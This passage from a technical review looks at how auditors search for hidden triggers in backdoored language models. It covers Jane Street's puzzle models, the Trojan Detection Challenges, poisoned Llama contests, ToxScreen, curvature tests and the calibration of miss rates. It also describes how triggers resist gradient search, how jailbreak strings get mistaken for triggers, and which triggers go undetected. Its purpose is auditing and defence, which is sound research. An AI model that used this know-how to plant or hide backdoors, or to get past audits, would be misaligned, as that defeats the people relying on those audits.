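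| Model | Candidate | Controls that seemed to support it | Jane Street's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Strings with "pi" produce the golden ratio | New questions | The first 15 digits of pi produce the golden ratio |
| 1 | A GCG string produces "ODE" repeatedly | Sibling and original models | A Game of Life board produces the next board |
| 1 | "Current date: October 2025" removes a refusal | 12 similar prompts had no effect | As above |
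| 1 | "Current year: 2025." leads to insecure login code | Reruns, and changes of wording that removed the effect | As above |
| 2 | A GCG string produces "Secret" repeatedly | Sibling and original models | Undisclosed |
| 3 | A GCG string produces "REF" repeatedly | Sibling and original models | Undisclosed |

### What the controls could establish

The sibling and original-model controls showed that GCG could get each payload more easily from the model in which the solvers had found it. The solvers had chosen each payload by amplifying that model's own changes, so they should have expected this difference whether the payload was planted or a side effect. If they had targeted the warm-up model's claim to be Claude, it might well have passed the same control against the original Qwen.

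GCG's failure on the original DeepSeek-V3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any capable chatbot will repeat "Secret" many times if asked, so inputs that produce this payload certainly exist for the original, but GCG didn't find a reliable one. The string it found for model 2 may have worked partly as a garbled request, because it contained "Secret" three times, along with "response", "twice" and the Chinese word for "output".

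Endless repetition is also hard to identify as a planted payload in model 3, because the model tended to repeat itself anyway. It answered "banana" by repeating the word, and one prompt made it repeat a German sentence about telegraph equipment 73 times. The solvers could have tested whether "REF" was special by using GCG to search for prompts that made the same model repeat each of, say, 20 arbitrary words. If GCG found those prompts as easily, the success with "REF" would show little more than a general tendency to loop.

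The Qwen comparison rightly tested whether the procedure would report a backdoor where there was none. But it covered only one much smaller model that had undergone broad chat training, whereas the large puzzle models had changes only in certain attention weights. A closer test would fine-tune those same weights in DeepSeek-V3 on harmless data, then run the whole procedure, including the choice of payload. That would be expensive, but an auditor could try it on a smaller model first.

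The solvers doubted their results, especially for models 1 and 2. They noted that GCG's strings for the large models were mostly unreadable, unlike the strings with "pi". They had more confidence in "REF" because three methods pointed to it: amplification, prompts sent to the unamplified model, and an analysis of the weight differences. But they chose the prompts using words the other two methods had suggested, and both of those methods started from the same weight differences, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Jane Street hasn't disclosed the backdoor in model 3, so "REF" could still have some connection to it.

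### Narrow effects without a planted trigger

Other entrants checked their candidate triggers by making small changes to the prompt. Kruger found that model 1 normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but agreed after "Current date: October 2025". Six other months, October in three other years and three prompts that gave only a year did not have this effect. October 2025 therefore looked like a planted trigger tied to that exact month.

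But an accidental trigger can be just as narrow as a planted one, so controls that show an effect is narrow don't show that anyone planted it. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 test prompts. If a harmless change of context removes a refusal 0.5 per cent of the time, those tests would produce about 26 accidental successes. Each would have a 94 per cent chance of passing 12 similar controls, meaning that none of the controls removed the refusal.

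tushard found another narrow effect in model 1. The system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the model write a login check that compared passwords in plain text, whereas without it the model used a safer method. The effect disappeared without the colon, or when tushard moved the sentence to the user's message. It worked for 2020, 2024 and 2030 but not 2026. "Hello." worked too, but "bananas" did not. This irregular pattern would make sense if the model were almost evenly balanced between two ways of writing the code, so that small changes could tip it either way.

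A sibling check was more useful for tushard's best candidate in model 2. In this format, a request for a haiku about spring or rain produced a reply laid out like a software tool's output, while a request about autumn or Paris produced an ordinary poem. Model 1 gave the same kind of reply to the spring request, so the effect was not specific to model 2.

Jane Street also warned entrants about effects the models shared with ordinary chatbots. In a passage that Kruger quotes, it calls the response to "hello claude" "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". It says jailbreak prompts also caused unrelated abnormal behaviour. Kruger now attributes the wrong answers to missing base-rate controls, which test how often similar prompts change a model's behaviour when no backdoor is involved.

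### How a solver found the Game of Life

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found model 1's backdoor using the weight differences, without searching over inputs. It broke each difference into its main directions and listed the tokens whose embeddings point in those directions. These tokens can suggest which inputs the changed weights respond to.

Three teams read model 1's weights in this way and reached different conclusions. The two solvers who used GCG saw a theme of clean energy in the later layers, with tokens such as "Renewable" and "atmospheric". Kruger picked out "October" and dismissed the many full stops and capital Os as noise. The solver in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* compared the layers and noticed that layers 3, 4 and 5 had changed in similar directions. Tokens such as "O" and ".O" stood out in all three. With help from Google's Gemini model, the solver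 guessed that these tokens formed a grid.

Any long list of tokens can suggest a theme, so the solver tested the guess by sending model 1 a three-by-three grid of full stops and Os. Model 1 counted each cell's living neighbours and produced the next board, then did the same for a second starting board. Both results follow the Game of Life rules exactly. Model 2 treated the first grid as a drawing of a diamond. Model 1 stopped producing the next board when the solver replaced the Os with Xs or put "Solve this:" before the grid.

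This is much stronger evidence than a repeated word. DeepSeek-V3 can probably play the Game of Life if asked, but neither grid came with any request. The hypothesis also predicted a different correct answer for each new board, and a side effect of customisation would be unlikely to produce those answers.

Kruger believes that amplifying the weight differences would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. This is doubtful, because the two GCG solvers amplified model 1's changes and got "ODE". *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests a possible reason. The warm-up model's changes were in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while the large models' changes were in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Amplifying attention changes may not bring out a payload when the prompt lacks the tokens that those layers respond to.

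## How often the search finds triggers known to be there

Jane Street's puzzle had only four models, too few to measure how often a search succeeds. In larger tests, researchers plant many triggers and compare them with what the searchers return. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) argues that recovering the malicious behaviour should be judged separately from recovering the exact trigger. The two measures have given very different results in public contests.

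### Finding patches in images

In one track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had to locate the trigger in each of 1,000 test image classifiers (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). Every classifier had a backdoor, and every trigger was a rectangular patch of random coloured pixels with its own size and position. Entrants could practise on 500 other classifiers with the answers supplied, and could use the images the classifiers had been trained on.

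Entrants had to mark the area of the patch but did not have to reproduce its colours. The organisers scored them by intersection over union, the area that the predicted patch $P$ and the true patch $T$ share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}$$

Suppose the true patch is 6 by 6 pixels, and the predicted patch is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The patches share 16 pixels and together cover 56, so the score is 28.6 per cent.

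The best team averaged 28.4 per cent, the next best 28.1 and the third 11.1. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6, although it had found the right corner in four of its developers' own models. An average of 28.4 could come from many near misses like the one above, or from a few accurate predictions and many failures, but Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning team's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time.

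Other tracks used similar networks but had easier tasks. In 98.6 per cent of cases, the best entrants correctly named the label that the backdoor produced. They also separated backdoored from clean networks with a ROC-AUC of 99.98 per cent. The winning team in the detection track relied largely on simple statistics of the weights. An auditor could therefore know that a network had a backdoor, and what it did, but have only a rough idea of where the trigger was.

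Some wrong answers may have been working triggers that nobody planted. Mazeika and colleagues think this was less of a problem than usual, because they trained the networks to behave normally when given an incorrect trigger. They also deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect, which probably contributed to Neural Cleanse's low score.

A 2024 contest tested whether people could recognise the triggers that entries recovered. Reese and colleagues describe an entry called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, writes a description of it and uses a diffusion model to draw a clearer version. The organisers showed the pictures to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

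| Kind of trigger | Share of people who identified each one | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

For styles, the pictures were no more useful than guessing. How well a trigger worked was also only weakly related to whether people could recognise it. The elephant-skin style set off its backdoor every time, while the fork did so only 31 per cent of the time. Entrants knew these 12 triggers in advance, so FEUD may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

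### Payloads without their triggers

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. According to CodaLab (2023), the site that hosted it, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, ten for each of 100 payloads. They gave entrants all the payloads and 200 of the triggers. For each remaining payload, entrants submitted 20 guesses of between 5 and 50 tokens. The two categories used models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

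Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, note that entrants also had the original model's weights. An auditor would rarely have so much help. But the organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches such as GCG and PEZ.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. The payload score compares the model's output with the intended payload. The other score, called recall, compares the guesses with the planted triggers. For one payload it is

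$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

where $Y$ contains the ten planted triggers and $X$ the 20 guesses. BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words two texts share. Each planted trigger is compared with the guess most like it, so a guess earns partial credit for a few common words. A recall of 16 per cent doesn't mean that an entrant found 16 per cent of the triggers. Suri's improvement from about 13 to 16 per cent, described earlier, was an improvement in this overlap score.

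Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Payload score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| PEZ | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| GCG, public version | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| ARCA | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | Not given | 14–17% |

The winning team could produce almost any payload, but its recall was within the range of guessing. Straznickas and colleagues, the winning team, report nearly the same figures: payload scores of 97 and 98 per cent in the two categories, recall of no more than 17 per cent for any entrant, and recall of about 14 to 16 per cent for random inputs. The standard searches had lower recall than random sentences, probably because their jumbled strings shared fewer words with the natural phrases the organisers had planted.

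The gap between the two versions of GCG came partly from a better loss. Straznickas and colleagues used a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the least likely tokens. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$ of an $m$-token payload, it is

$$\text{mm}_\omega=\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\omega\ell_j}\right)$$

where a larger $\omega$ puts more weight on the worst token. In the earlier example, two 20-token payloads had almost the same average loss, about 0.35, although the model would hardly ever produce the first token of one of them. With $\omega$ set to 1, mellowmax gives 3.9 for that payload and 0.36 for the other, so the search no longer treats them as equally good.

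They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. The contest required 1,600 strings within two days on one A100 processor. The work would have taken about 53 hours at the old speed but took less than eight after tuning. Results for an untuned GCG are therefore a poor guide to how well the method can produce payloads.

But a better search for payloads didn't recover more triggers. A likely reason is that most planted triggers had a higher loss than some of the strings around them. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers, where it should have stayed if no nearby string had a lower loss. It stayed at only about 33 per cent of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and at 5.5 per cent in the practice version. Fifty steps lowered the loss by about 30 per cent in the final version and 70 per cent in the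 practice version.

For most of these triggers, therefore, a search that reached the planted trigger would have moved away from it. More computing power would not fix this, because other strings have a lower loss. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the loss, but none gave the planted triggers a lower loss than other strings.

Triggers may still be easier to recover from a model with a single backdoor than the contest results suggest. The contest's models had 1,000 triggers each, and these seem to have interacted. Starting from the known trigger for one payload, GCG sometimes found a string that produced an unrelated payload in one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues also expect that detecting whether a model has been corrupted would be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the contest didn't test this.

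### Comparing five poisoned models

A contest in 2024 produced the first clear recoveries. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Each trigger was a universal backdoor, a string that stopped the model from refusing any request it was added to. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. They had a reward model that scored how safe each answer was, and hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

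The organisers ranked the 12 valid entries by total reward score across the five models, where less safe answers score lower. The last column below gives each score as a share of the planted triggers' effect.

| Strings added to the requests | Total reward | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third-placed team, Cod | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed entrant, Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | 84% |
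| Winning team, TML | −33.4 | 91% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the model whose trigger Mitka recovered exactly, TML submitted an accidental trigger that shared no token with the planted one and worked better by the contest's scoring, with a reward of −7.1 compared with −5.2. A lower-placed entrant's string also beat the planted trigger in this model, with a reward of −6.0, but no entry did so in the other four models.

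TML and Mitka both compared the models' embedding tables. All five models had the same starting point, and a quarter of each model's poisoned training data contained its trigger. The embeddings of the trigger's tokens should therefore have moved unusually far. For each token $i$, the entrants measured the distance between its embeddings in models $r$ and $s$:

$$d_i=\lVert v_i^{r}-v_i^{s}\rVert_2$$

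A large distance could come from either model's trigger, so TML compared each model with the other four, listed the 1,000 most changed tokens each time, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. 62 tokens can form about 916 million five-token strings, compared with $3.4\times10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary. TML then replaced one token at a time at random and kept the changes that lowered the reward.

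Mitka averaged each token's distances across the other four models. In one model, only four word fragments stood out, but they suggested an English phrase, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces. Mitka then ordered the pieces by comparing how the different models represented each possible arrangement, without generating and scoring answers.

Gradients also helped in this small contest, but mostly with producing the behaviour, whereas comparing the models led to planted triggers. Two of the models usually refused in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This produced the TML string that beat the planted trigger. Cod combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters the best strings found so far, and GCG gave Cod its largest improvements.

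Rando and colleagues warn that auditors are unlikely to have several models with matching embedding tables and different poisoned datasets. A lower share of poisoned examples might also leave fainter traces in the embeddings. The team poisoned 25 per cent of examples to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5 per cent sufficient.

Comparison with a single clean model can be less precise. Khilar compared the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original's, and a word from the planted trigger ranked between 370th and 666th. That is too low to identify the trigger, but it is within the top 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary. A search restricted to the top 1,000 tokens, like TML's lists, would still have included the word.

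### ToxScreen

ToxScreen, released in July 2026, is a much larger test that gives the searcher less help. Its roughly 800 models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues used several kinds of trigger, including the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang. In some models the trigger was a discussion of a particular person. For every configuration they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

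They assume the auditor has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. The table shows the percentage of the time that the strongest backdoor of each kind produced its payload.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels unsafe requests "safe" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
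| Becomes very negative | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Becomes negative about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Some backdoors barely worked, so the overall recovery rate depends partly on how well training implanted them. Failing to find a trigger that works only 5 per cent of the time is a minor miss.

GCG recovered none of the planted triggers and found general jailbreaks instead. It searched for a five-token suffix that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The search ran for up to 300 steps of 256 candidates each, stopping early after 40 steps without improvement. Hughes and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded moving the activations away from refusal. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this version found more effective jailbreaks but also recovered no triggers.

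This is a fairly weak test of what GCG can do. Each run tested at most 76,800 strings, and GCG's results depend heavily on chance, so more restarts might have helped. The search also used five tokens even when the trigger was a single token, which gave it many more ways to find a jailbreak. It optimised for an agreeable opening, which suits a backdoor that removes refusals but has little to do with one that makes answers negative. A suffix search could also miss backdoors that respond only to triggers at the start of a prompt. But the 2023 contest suggests that a stronger search would mainly have found better jailbreaks, because a well-tuned GCG found inputs that produced nearly every payload in that contest and still recovered triggers no better than guessing.

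The token look-up described earlier, which ranks about 24,000 candidates by attack success rate, did much better. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger removed refusals 97 per cent of the time and ranked first.

The ranking didn't always identify the trigger, though. In a Qwen model trained to call unsafe requests safe, 97 per cent of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking first was almost no evidence that a token had been planted. In another Qwen model, so many tokens removed refusals that the planted one ranked 345th. In an OLMo model that labelled requests, the trigger ranked 23rd. The look-up therefore requires both an effective backdoor and a trigger that stands out from everything else that produces the payload. Hughes and colleagues' claim that it works wherever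 the backdoor is effective is too strong.

Hughes and colleagues gave the look-up help that an auditor wouldn't have by including the planted trigger in the pool and testing every candidate in the position used in training. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token only 16 per cent of the time. To find a single-token trigger, an auditor could test the whole vocabulary, which would take about six times as much computation, and try both ends of the prompt. For phrases, the auditor would still have to find the right combination of tokens.

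### The curvature test

Hughes and colleagues also tried to distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They proposed that a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal, while a planted trigger makes the model bypass the weights it normally uses to refuse.

The test starts with a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. To get it, the auditor finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusal and measures how far the current activations point that way. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights shows how much each weight affects the refusal. The test then asks how this gradient changes when the input changes:

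$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

A made-up model with one weight $w$ and one input $x$ shows why this might help. Let the model's tendency to refuse be $B=wx$, with $w=2$ and $x=3$, so that $B=6$. Suppose a jailbreak subtracts 5, giving $B=wx-5=1$, and a planted trigger divides by 6, giving $B=wx/6=1$. $B$ is the same in both cases, but its second derivative with respect to $w$ and $x$ stays at 1 with the jailbreak and falls to about 0.17 with the trigger, because only the trigger weakens the connection between the input and the weight.

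In a real model, $M$ is an enormous table. The test summarises it with $\sigma_1$, the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a small change to the input. An auditor can estimate $\sigma_1$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $M$ without ever storing the table, at a cost of about two backward passes per multiplication. Hughes and colleagues limit the calculation to the last few layers. They then compare each candidate $c$ with the same prompt without it:

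$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. Filtering for candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30 per cent and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For other payloads, a direction for the relevant behaviour replaces the refusal direction.

The evidence for this is thin. The plot shows one average per model size for the planted triggers, so "nearly all" refers to at most six points, and an average can hide individual failures. The paper also gives a different cut-off, 0.70, in its method description, and reports no test of either cut-off on models that weren't used to choose it. The companion post reports that combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered 42 per cent of planted triggers, compared with none for either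 version of GCG. That is a large improvement, but this scan also ranked candidates from a prepared list.

The curvature test also can't distinguish the planted phrase from related phrases that set off the same backdoor, so it is more useful for recognising a backdoor's effect than for identifying the attacker's exact words. In a Llama model trained to respond to references to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97 per cent of the time. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, well below the cut-off. Nobody had planted those phrases, but an auditor would still want to know about them.

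Even without the trigger, some of the models looked suspicious. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random token removed refusals 53 per cent of the time. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other tests barely changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured these changes against matched clean models, which they assume an auditor doesn't have.

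They consider their own backdoors unrealistic, because crude fine-tuning damaged the models in ways ordinary checks would detect. They conclude that a defence that fails on these models will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. That is reasonable for triggers that depend on a situation or an idea, but less clearly so for single tokens. The fine-tuning also made many unrelated tokens work as jailbreaks, which made the planted trigger hard to pick out. A more careful backdoor with a one-token trigger might stand out better in a look-up.

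Results published in October 2026 are more encouraging for short phrases. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* tested CSO, the search that builds triggers token by token, on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the phrase "Tell me seriously", CSO recovered 212 of 240 planted tokens (88 per cent) across eight settings, while the comparison method recovered 87 of the 240. For the two-token trigger "Briefly", CSO recovered 65 of 80 tokens and the comparison method none. Both methods found the single token "seriously" every time. These results may differ from ToxScreen's partly because of the payload. A search for a trigger that removes refusals can find an ordinary jailbreak instead, and there may be fewer accidental ways to make answers much longer.

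### TrojAI's verdict and its warning

The final report of the TrojAI programme, published in January 2026, calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitions, especially as the models got larger. The report also warns that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The two statements concern different tasks and models.

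TrojAI scored entrants on whether they could tell backdoored models from clean ones, without requiring them to recover the trigger. Reese and colleagues list results for inversion methods in 17 rounds. The best ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in most of the image and text rounds, and 1.00 in the language-model round. The 2022 challenge had already shown that methods can be much better at detecting backdoored models than at recovering their triggers.

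The programme also used the word "inversion" broadly. BAIT, which had a perfect score in the language-model round, reconstructs the payload without looking for the trigger. Another method reached 1.00 on models that choose actions in a simple game by measuring how small changes to the input affect those choices, though Reese and colleagues say it does not explicitly perform trigger inversion. The verdict therefore covers a family of methods that look for unusual responses to inputs, including some that do not recover a trigger.

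The language-model round was also a favourable test. It included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weak backdoors are not always harder to detect. In an earlier round on question answering, switching to less reliable backdoors lowered the detectors' ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

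The warning is about cases that these rounds mostly left out. It covers triggers that are abstract ideas or depend on the conversation, as well as the number of possible text inputs. The programme did not include reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters. A concealed disposition like those in AuditBench may have no trigger to invert.

"Obsolete" is still too strong a word for simple backdoors. In ToxScreen, a single planted token stood out clearly in a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest that TrojAI covered. Testing every token in a vocabulary takes a lot of compute at that scale, but it is possible. The number of strings to test grows much faster with trigger length than the compute per test grows with model size, and if the trigger is an idea, no list of strings can include every way of expressing it.

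## What it means when the search finds nothing

If backdoors are uncommon, most audits will find none. That result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find a trigger if the model had one.

GCG always returns something, so an empty result means that no candidate passed the checks the auditor chose beforehand. In ToxScreen, GCG returned jailbreaks from models that contained planted triggers. An auditor who rightly dismissed those jailbreaks as accidental would have recorded an empty result for a backdoored model.

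### Four explanations

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger exists | The model is an ordinary chatbot | Look for signs of a backdoor with a method that doesn't search over inputs |
| The trigger lies outside the searched space | The search tries five-token endings, but the trigger is a writing style | Plant a trigger of that kind in a copy of the model and see whether the search can return anything that sets it off |
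| The optimiser missed it | The right string was allowed, but the search never reached it | Run the same search on a problem that has a known solution |
| The target was wrong | The search looks for agreeable openings, but the payload is insecure code | Plant a trigger in a copy and measure the loss on the trigger itself |

No experiment directly confirms that a trigger is absent, but absence becomes more likely as the auditor rules out other explanations for finding nothing. The auditor could also look for a trigger another way, by comparing the weights with the original model's or by making the model leak training examples, as Microsoft's scanner does. If either method turns up a phrase that sets off the behaviour, the search missed a trigger.

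A search can fail because of both the space it covers and the target it optimises for. In the ToxScreen models that turn negative about one person, a question about a carmaker's factories was enough to make them criticise its owner. Hughes and colleagues call this backdoor invisible to token-level search and to anyone who doesn't already suspect that person. The person's name would fit into five tokens, so a search could reach it in principle. But the auditor would need a loss that measures negativity about that person, which few would think to write.

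A search can return useless strings because the optimiser is too weak or because the target is wrong. To find out which, the auditor can plant a trigger in a copy of the model, run the search on the copy, and compare the lowest loss it reaches with the loss of the planted trigger. In Shen and colleagues' test on Llama 2, the searches stopped far above the planted trigger's loss, so the optimiser was too weak. If the planted trigger had a loss of 0.8 and the search had reached 0.3, the target would be wrong, because other strings would have a lower loss than the trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the problem was usually the target.

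Targets based on activations need the same test. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction associated with a behaviour, such as refusal, often doesn't match the way a backdoor changes that behaviour. A search that pushes activations along the usual refusal direction may therefore score well on its target but lead to jailbreaks rather than the backdoor's trigger.

### How far the probability should fall

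Let $r$ be the probability of a backdoor before the search, $m$ the miss rate and $c$ the share of clean models on which the search also finds nothing. After an empty result, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{empty})=\frac{r\,m}{r\,m+(1-r)\,c}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have backdoors. A search finds nothing in 95 per cent of the clean models and misses 20 per cent of the backdoored ones, so it comes back empty on 855 clean models and 20 backdoored ones. An empty result therefore lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent (20 out of 875).

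| Search | Backdoored models with an empty result | Probability of a backdoor after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% | 20 | 2.3% |
| Misses 84% | 84 | 8.9% |
| Does no better than on clean models | 95 | 10% |
| Misses 20%, but cannot express half the triggers | 57.5 | 6.3% |

In the last row, 50 of the backdoored models have triggers that the search cannot express, such as topics or styles. The search finds nothing on 95 per cent of these, the same rate as on clean models, which gives 47.5 empty results. It also misses 10 of the 50 models whose triggers it can express.

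Improving the optimiser helps only with triggers the search can express. Even if the search found all of these, the probability in the last row would fall only to 5.3 per cent. Repeating the search has the same limit. If two runs failed independently, two empty results would lower the 2.3 per cent to 0.5, but the 6.3 per cent only to 5.5. Real runs also tend to fail together, because they share a target and a set of prompts.

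The starting probability matters too. An auditor who has reason to distrust the supplier and starts at 50 per cent would still be at 17 per cent after the search that misses 20 per cent found nothing. The false-alarm rate matters less. If only 80 per cent of clean models gave an empty result, the 2.3 per cent would rise to 2.7 per cent.

### Estimating the miss rate

The miss rate is the number that the auditor most needs and usually doesn't have. Published rates range from CSO's recovery of most tokens in a short phrase to GCG's failure on every ToxScreen trigger, so an auditor can't simply borrow one. The alternative is to measure it:

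1. Make copies of the clean original, or of a similar model if the original isn't available.
2. Have a colleague plant a different harmless trigger in each of, say, 20 copies, and fine-tune another 20 without a trigger.
3. Fix the search settings and the rules for accepting a candidate.
4. Search all 40 copies without knowing which ones have triggers, and count the misses and false alarms.

Suppose the search finds all 20 triggers. The estimated miss rate is zero, but 20 successes could be partly luck. The highest miss rate that would still produce them 5 per cent of the time satisfies

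$$(1-m)^{20}=0.05,\qquad m=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

so at 95 per cent confidence the search could still miss about 14 per cent of such triggers. In the example above, a miss rate of 14 per cent gives a probability of 1.6 per cent after an empty result, or 6.0 per cent if the search can't express half the triggers. Bringing the limit down to 5 per cent would take 59 successes out of 59. If the search misses two of the 20, the limit rises to 28 per cent.

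These limits apply only to triggers like the planted ones. In fremko's test on Qwen, for example, the planted single tokens stood out but the planted phrase did not. If that test had used twenty single tokens and no phrases, it would have shown a low miss rate without revealing the problem with phrases. Testing 20 copies with the same trigger is also not the same as running 20 independent tests. The planted triggers should vary in length, position and rarity, and some should be weak, because a backdoor that works only half the time may be harder to find.

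The search method also has to be calibrated on the same kind of model and task as the one being searched. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods that worked for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, and that adapting them took the TrojAI teams significant work. They also warn that nobody can be certain a model is clean even after a backdoor has been removed. A search that finds nothing in a repaired model therefore needs separate calibration on copies that have gone through the same repair.

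Calibration measures how well a search finds the kinds of triggers that auditors thought to plant. An attacker who knows which kinds those are can choose another, so the search will probably miss a capable attacker's triggers more often than it missed the planted ones.

### Problems with a known solution

Planting triggers tests the whole procedure, but Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to test the optimiser by itself. They first used two search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to look for up to 30 tokens that would make chat models produce toxic words. On Vicuna, a model fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 6 to 8 per cent of attempts and GBDA in at most 1 per cent. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

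Carlini and colleagues tested the search on GPT-2 problems that they knew had solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket is more likely. They took many passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million strings in front of each one, and noted the rarest next token that resulted. The search then had to find a string that produced this token. About one string in a million would work, and the search could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also gave it extra tokens to make the task easier.

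| Tokens the search could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The search fails on 89 per cent of solvable problems, so its failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Trying a million strings at random would solve a typical problem about 63 per cent of the time.

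Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, including two built on Vicuna. Because pixels can change smoothly, ordinary gradient descent worked, and in every case it found an image that made the model produce the toxic output. This showed that some inputs could defeat Vicuna's training, although they were images rather than text. The researchers conjectured that a better text search would also succeed.

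GCG appeared a month later and is much better at producing payloads. If a current search cannot produce a short fixed payload, a weak optimiser is a less likely explanation than it was for ARCA, though still worth checking. But searches have not improved in the same way at recovering planted triggers, so a more useful test today would be to plant a trigger and check whether the search recovers it.

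GPT-2's rare outputs are also an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor, because nobody trained GPT-2 to connect those strings with those tokens. A planted trigger might be easier to find because training has strengthened the connection, or harder because the loss stays flat until the whole phrase is present.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient search also fails if the gradient doesn't indicate which way to change the input. For example, if a model rounds every pixel to black or white before processing the image, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the search stays where it started, even though the model may still be easy to fool.

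Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often researchers had mistaken uninformative gradients for robustness. They examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven owed their apparent strength to uninformative gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

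Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each cause. Where a step had no usable gradient, they ran the model normally but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. PEZ handles the rounding of embeddings to real tokens in much the same way. For random defences they averaged the gradient over many random draws, and for very long computations they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables. They broke one of the seven defences partially and the other six completely, reducing the accuracy of those six to between 0 and 9 per cent when tested without additional adversarial training.

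They also listed five warning signs, which translate fairly directly to trigger search:

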